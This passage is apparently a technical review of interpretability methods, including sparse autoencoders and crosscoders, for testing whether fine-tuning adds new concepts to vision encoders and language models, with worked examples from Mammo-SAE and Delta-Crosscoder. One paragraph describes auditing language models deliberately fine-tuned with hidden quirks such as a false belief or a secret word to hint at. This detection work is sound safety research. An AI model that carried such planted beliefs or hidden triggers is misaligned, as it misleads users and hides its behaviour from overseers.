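The cheapest check is to compare the reconstruction error on the two models' activations for the same images. Adaptation may add the same vector to every image, which raises the error without representing any concept, so the average error vector should be subtracted first. With $r = z - \hat{z}$ and bars for averages over images, the share of the variation that the dictionary misses is

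$$\frac{\sum \lVert r - \bar{r} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert^2}$$

A rare concept can have little effect on the overall error. The new vector in the first row adds 1 to the squared error of an image that contains it, but only 0.01 to the average if it appears in one image in 100. Researchers should therefore make the comparison class by class. They could also train a linear probe on the error vectors alone. If the probe separates the new classes much better after adaptation than before, the dictionary is missing something that matters for the task.

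This check can't catch the second row, where the error is zero. To catch that case, the researcher needs to train a second dictionary on the adapted model and look for latents with no counterpart in the first. Many latents will lack a counterpart because retraining an autoencoder changes many of them even when the model stays the same, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found. Suppose 30% of the adapted model's latents have no match in the original dictionary, but 28% also have no match after retraining on the original model. Then adaptation accounts for very little of the difference.

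High overlap also needs a baseline, which two unrelated encoders can provide. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary shared by separately trained vision models. Some of its concepts were active only for DINOv2 and concerned depth, perspective and geometry. Others were active only for SigLIP and responded both to a thing and to its written name. A dictionary can therefore reveal differences between unrelated encoders, but those encoders may also share many concepts. If they overlapped nearly as much as CLIP and its adapted version do, the overlap between the two CLIP versions would be weak evidence that adaptation added no new concepts.

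Lim and colleagues did part of the second check when they repeated the masking experiment with an autoencoder trained on a MaPLe model. But they did not match the latents of the two dictionaries one by one. That model was also adapted to ImageNet, which was not the dataset where adaptation changed the latents most, so a dictionary trained on the EuroSAT model would have been more informative. They published no comparison of reconstruction error before and after adaptation, and no baseline from an unrelated model.

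### Why a frozen encoder may favour reuse

The adaptation method matters as well, because MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights fixed. In one attention head, let $o$ be the output for a patch without MaPLe's added vectors. If nothing else changes, the output with them is

$$o' = (1 - \alpha)\,o + \alpha\,v$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the patch's attention that goes to the added vectors, and $v$ is the average of what they contribute. The share depends on the patch, so an added vector can work as a crude detector. But it can detect only what CLIP's fixed weights already make available at that layer, and fixed weights process the result afterwards. Updating the weights removes this restriction. Lim and colleagues left full fine-tuning to future work.

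A frozen encoder can still serve very different tasks. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2, with eight active for each patch vector. They then converted the weights of linear classifiers for three tasks into weights on the latents, using the same calculation that copies a linear probe onto a dictionary. They calculated each latent's importance for a task by multiplying its weight by its average activation.

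The three tasks mostly used different latents. Object recognition used a wide range, while the 50 most important latents for outlining objects all responded to edges and contours. Depth estimation relied on latents for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Because DINOv2 stayed frozen, all three tasks had to reuse what it already detected. The study therefore shows how much remapping can achieve with a rich encoder, but not whether fine-tuning would have added anything.

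Fel and colleagues also found latents that complicate any judgement based on heat maps. For several animal classes, one of the three most important latents was active everywhere except on the animal. It looked like a background detector, but it became inactive when the researchers masked the animal.

### Fine-tuned mammography models

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) compares two versions of Mammo-CLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms and radiologists' reports. The pretrained version keeps the image encoder fixed and adds a linear classifier. The fine-tuned version trains the encoder and classifier together, so the encoder's weights change. The tests used VinDr-Mammo, a collection of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, and covered masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits) that radiologists had marked.

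Nakka trained a single autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the final layer of the model fine-tuned for calcifications, then used it for every other model. This reverses the design of Lim and colleagues. An autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model can have a latent for a concept that fine-tuning created, but it may have none for a concept that fine-tuning erased.

The dictionary fitted the other models well enough to preserve their predictions. Replacing activations with reconstructions lowered AUROC by less than 2% for both findings, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives those AUROC values and shows how well the ten latents most active for each finding matched the areas that radiologists had marked. The match is the mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nakka drew a box around the strongest 5% of each heat map and counted it as correct if its overlap with the marked box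 was at least a quarter of the total area covered by the two boxes.

| | Calcification, pretrained | Calcification, fine-tuned | Mass, pretrained | Mass, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with reconstructions | 0.933 | 0.979 | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| Match, average of ten latents | 0.033 | 0.107 | 0.028 | 0.168 |
| Match, best latent | 0.085 | 0.278 | 0.053 | 0.316 |

Fine-tuning improved the average match for both findings. Nakka describes the improvement as consistent, but the fine-tuned model did better at only seven of the ten ranks for each finding. For calcifications, the latents ranked second to fourth matched the marked areas worse than their pretrained counterparts. Nakka also judged from the heat maps that the calcification latents fitted the marked areas well and the mass latents poorly, but the measured match was higher for masses.

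The choice of dictionary may explain some of the gap between the models. Latents trained on the fine-tuned model's activations may not suit the pretrained model, which might do better with a dictionary trained on its own activations.

Nakka also averaged each latent's activation over images with and without a calcification. The two averages differed more after fine-tuning, and one latent, number 13867, came to dominate the images with calcifications. Fine-tuning almost has to produce this result, because it trains the encoder to separate those two groups. The plots therefore don't show whether the latent was a new concept or an amplified old one. A direct test would measure how well that latent alone identifies images with calcifications in the pretrained model. If it already ranked those images above the others, even with weak activations, fine-tuning amplified it.

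A few latents carried most of the useful information. Keeping about ten per class and setting the rest to zero almost restored the original AUROC in several cases, and removing more than ten made it fall sharply.

Some of the top latents responded to areas outside any lesion. Latent 15699 was active on a background region in both models, whether or not a calcification was present. Nakka takes this as evidence that the fine-tuned model still relies partly on confounding features. This is weak evidence, because a latent that is equally active on images with and without calcifications adds about the same amount to every score and can't separate them by itself. Nakka removed latents only in groups, so the effect of removing this one alone is unknown. The object-dependent latents in DINOv2 are another reason to test such a latent before calling it a confounder.

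### Low-rank updates and training from scratch

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between adding tokens and updating every weight. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 update has 16,000 trained numbers instead of a million.

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, used this method to adapt LLaVA into three versions, trained to emphasise places, colours or sentiments. For captions containing a given word, such as "bus", they clustered the activations of the original and adapted models separately and treated each cluster's centre as a concept. They then matched each concept in the original model to the nearest one in the adapted model and compared the words associated with each. Some concepts became slightly more specialised,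 while others shared few words with their nearest match, and they describe these as concepts that emerged or disappeared.

Yet they also report that they could recover most of the new concepts from the old ones. They took the images in an old cluster, averaged the change in their activations, and added this shift to the cluster's centre. If $A$ is the set of images in the cluster, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are image $m$'s activations before and after fine-tuning, then

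$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{m \in A} a_m + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{m \in A}(b_m - a_m) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{m \in A} b_m$$

The shifted concept is the adapted model's average for the same images, so a good recovery means that the adapted model still groups the images in much the same way. It doesn't mean that the original model already had the concept, because the shift comes from the adapted model. The activations came from LLaVA's language model, so they aren't evidence that its CLIP image encoder started to detect anything new.

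Training from scratch is a useful comparison because new concepts must appear at some point. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed a small vision transformer through 300 passes over ImageNet. They used two methods to check whether a latent from one stage of training was present at another. In the first, they applied the same autoencoder to both stages and correlated the latent's activations across images. In the second, they trained a separate autoencoder at each stage and looked for the latent with the most similar activations.

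Järve and colleagues explain that the first measure isn't enough because a low correlation can mean that the concept disappeared, rotated to another direction or split into several. The second measure tolerates rotation, but it fails if either autoencoder doesn't learn the concept. The researchers kept the higher of the two values, so a latent with correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 gets 0.7. This avoids many false reports of loss, but it makes a new concept harder to recognise, since one chance resemblance is enough to link it to an old one.

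The dictionaries did show specialisation. After one pass through the data, 70 of 825 active latents (8%) responded mainly to a single class, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) by the end of training. Latents moved between layers mostly early in training, and those in deeper layers settled first. A pretrained encoder starts from that settled state, so fine-tuning may well change fewer concepts, but Järve and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work.

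### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the choice between one model's dictionary and the other's by learning from both. It gives every latent a single activation but two dictionary vectors, one for each model. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the two models' activations for the same input. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, take as their starting point, the crosscoder computes

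$$a = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(Ez + E'z')\big), \qquad \hat{z} = Da, \qquad \hat{z}' = D'a$$

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Training reduces the reconstruction error of both models together. Afterwards, the lengths of a latent's two vectors indicate which model uses it:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d'_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert + \lVert d'_i \rVert}$$

An $R_i$ near 0.5 means that the two models share the latent, and an $R_i$ near 1 means that it is specific to the adapted model. A latent whose vectors have length 0.1 in the original model and 0.9 in the adapted one has an $R_i$ of 0.9. Unlike a fixed dictionary, a crosscoder can also follow a concept whose direction differs between the models, because each latent has a separate vector for each model.

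Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, applied the method to a vision transformer. They trained it on five tasks in turn, each with two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a crosscoder on the five resulting versions of the model. For each task, they followed the five latents that mattered most. The vectors of these latents tended to lengthen while the model learned the task and shorten as it learned later ones, and accuracy on the old tasks also fell.

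Masip and colleagues then tested whether the old concepts were still intact but disconnected from the classes, the reverse of remapping. They built new classifiers for the old tasks from the latents' current vectors. This restored accuracy for the first task but barely helped with the others, so the concepts for those tasks had probably weakened. They call the results preliminary because of the small scale. Their measurements are averages over five latents, so they don't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that became stronger. The most important latent for the first task also seemed to respond to backgrounds.

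### How a crosscoder can miss a small change

Suppose the original activation is $(2,\ 1)$ and fine-tuning changes it to $(2,\ 1.2)$. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as $(2,\ 1.1)$ has a total squared error of 0.02, compared with a total squared length of 10.44, so it accounts for 99.8% of the squared length even though it misses the whole change.

Only a fixed number of latents can be active, which makes this worse, because a shared latent reduces the error for both models while a model-specific latent reduces it for only one. If the new concept is also rare or weak, representing it reduces the error only a little. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found this bias in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later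 than the shared ones. Reserving some latents for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally produced more false positives.

Kassem and colleagues address the problem by making the change itself something the crosscoder must predict. They set aside 80% of the latents for differences and add the loss

$$\lVert (z' - z) - (D' - D)\,a_\Delta \rVert^2$$

where $a_\Delta$ contains only the activations of those latents. In the example above, predicting no change would make this loss 0.04, the full squared size of the change. They also train on text that the two models wrote in reply to prompts, because the replies bring out the differences.

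Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten language models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow, known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word to hint at. A method succeeded if it found a latent that matched the peculiarity and changed the model's behaviour when they raised or lowered it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten cases, a crosscoder with designated shared latents in six, and the standard BatchTopK version in four. (The paper lists five successes for one setting of the standard version but gives the total as four.) When they compared two identical copies of a model, $R_i$ stayed between about 0.49 and 0.51 for the latents reserved for differences, so the extra loss did not create a false difference.

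Even a latent that is specific to the fine-tuned model may not be a new concept. In several cases, adding such a latent's vector to the original model's activations produced the same behaviour. Kassem and colleagues interpreted this, for one group of models, as a sign that the ability was already present but normally inactive. It shows at least that the original model's later layers could already use the vector.

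Crosscoders can also indicate a new concept where there is none. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined latents that seemed to exist only in a chat-tuned language model. Most of those found with the older penalty on the sum of activations were not specific to that model. The penalty can shrink a latent's vector for the original model to zero even though that model has the concept, or other latents can represent the concept there. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard method can also fail when models differ greatly, as it overestimated what two language models of different designs had in common.

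Apart from the artificial data, all the evidence about missed and false differences comes from language models, and image encoders may behave differently. Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss transfers to image encoders because it needs only two activations for the same image, but its training on model replies doesn't transfer directly because image encoders don't generate replies.

Researchers could test how sensitive any of these methods is for images by planting a concept in an encoder. They would choose a concept that a linear probe can't find in the original encoder's activations, fine-tune the encoder until a probe finds it easily, and then check whether the comparison reports a new latent. Repeating the test with weaker and rarer concepts would show how small a change the method can detect, and running the comparison on an unchanged copy of the encoder would reveal false alarms. Lim and colleagues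 ran no such test, so the near absence of newly active latents on most of their datasets doesn't set a clear limit on how much the encoder could have learned.
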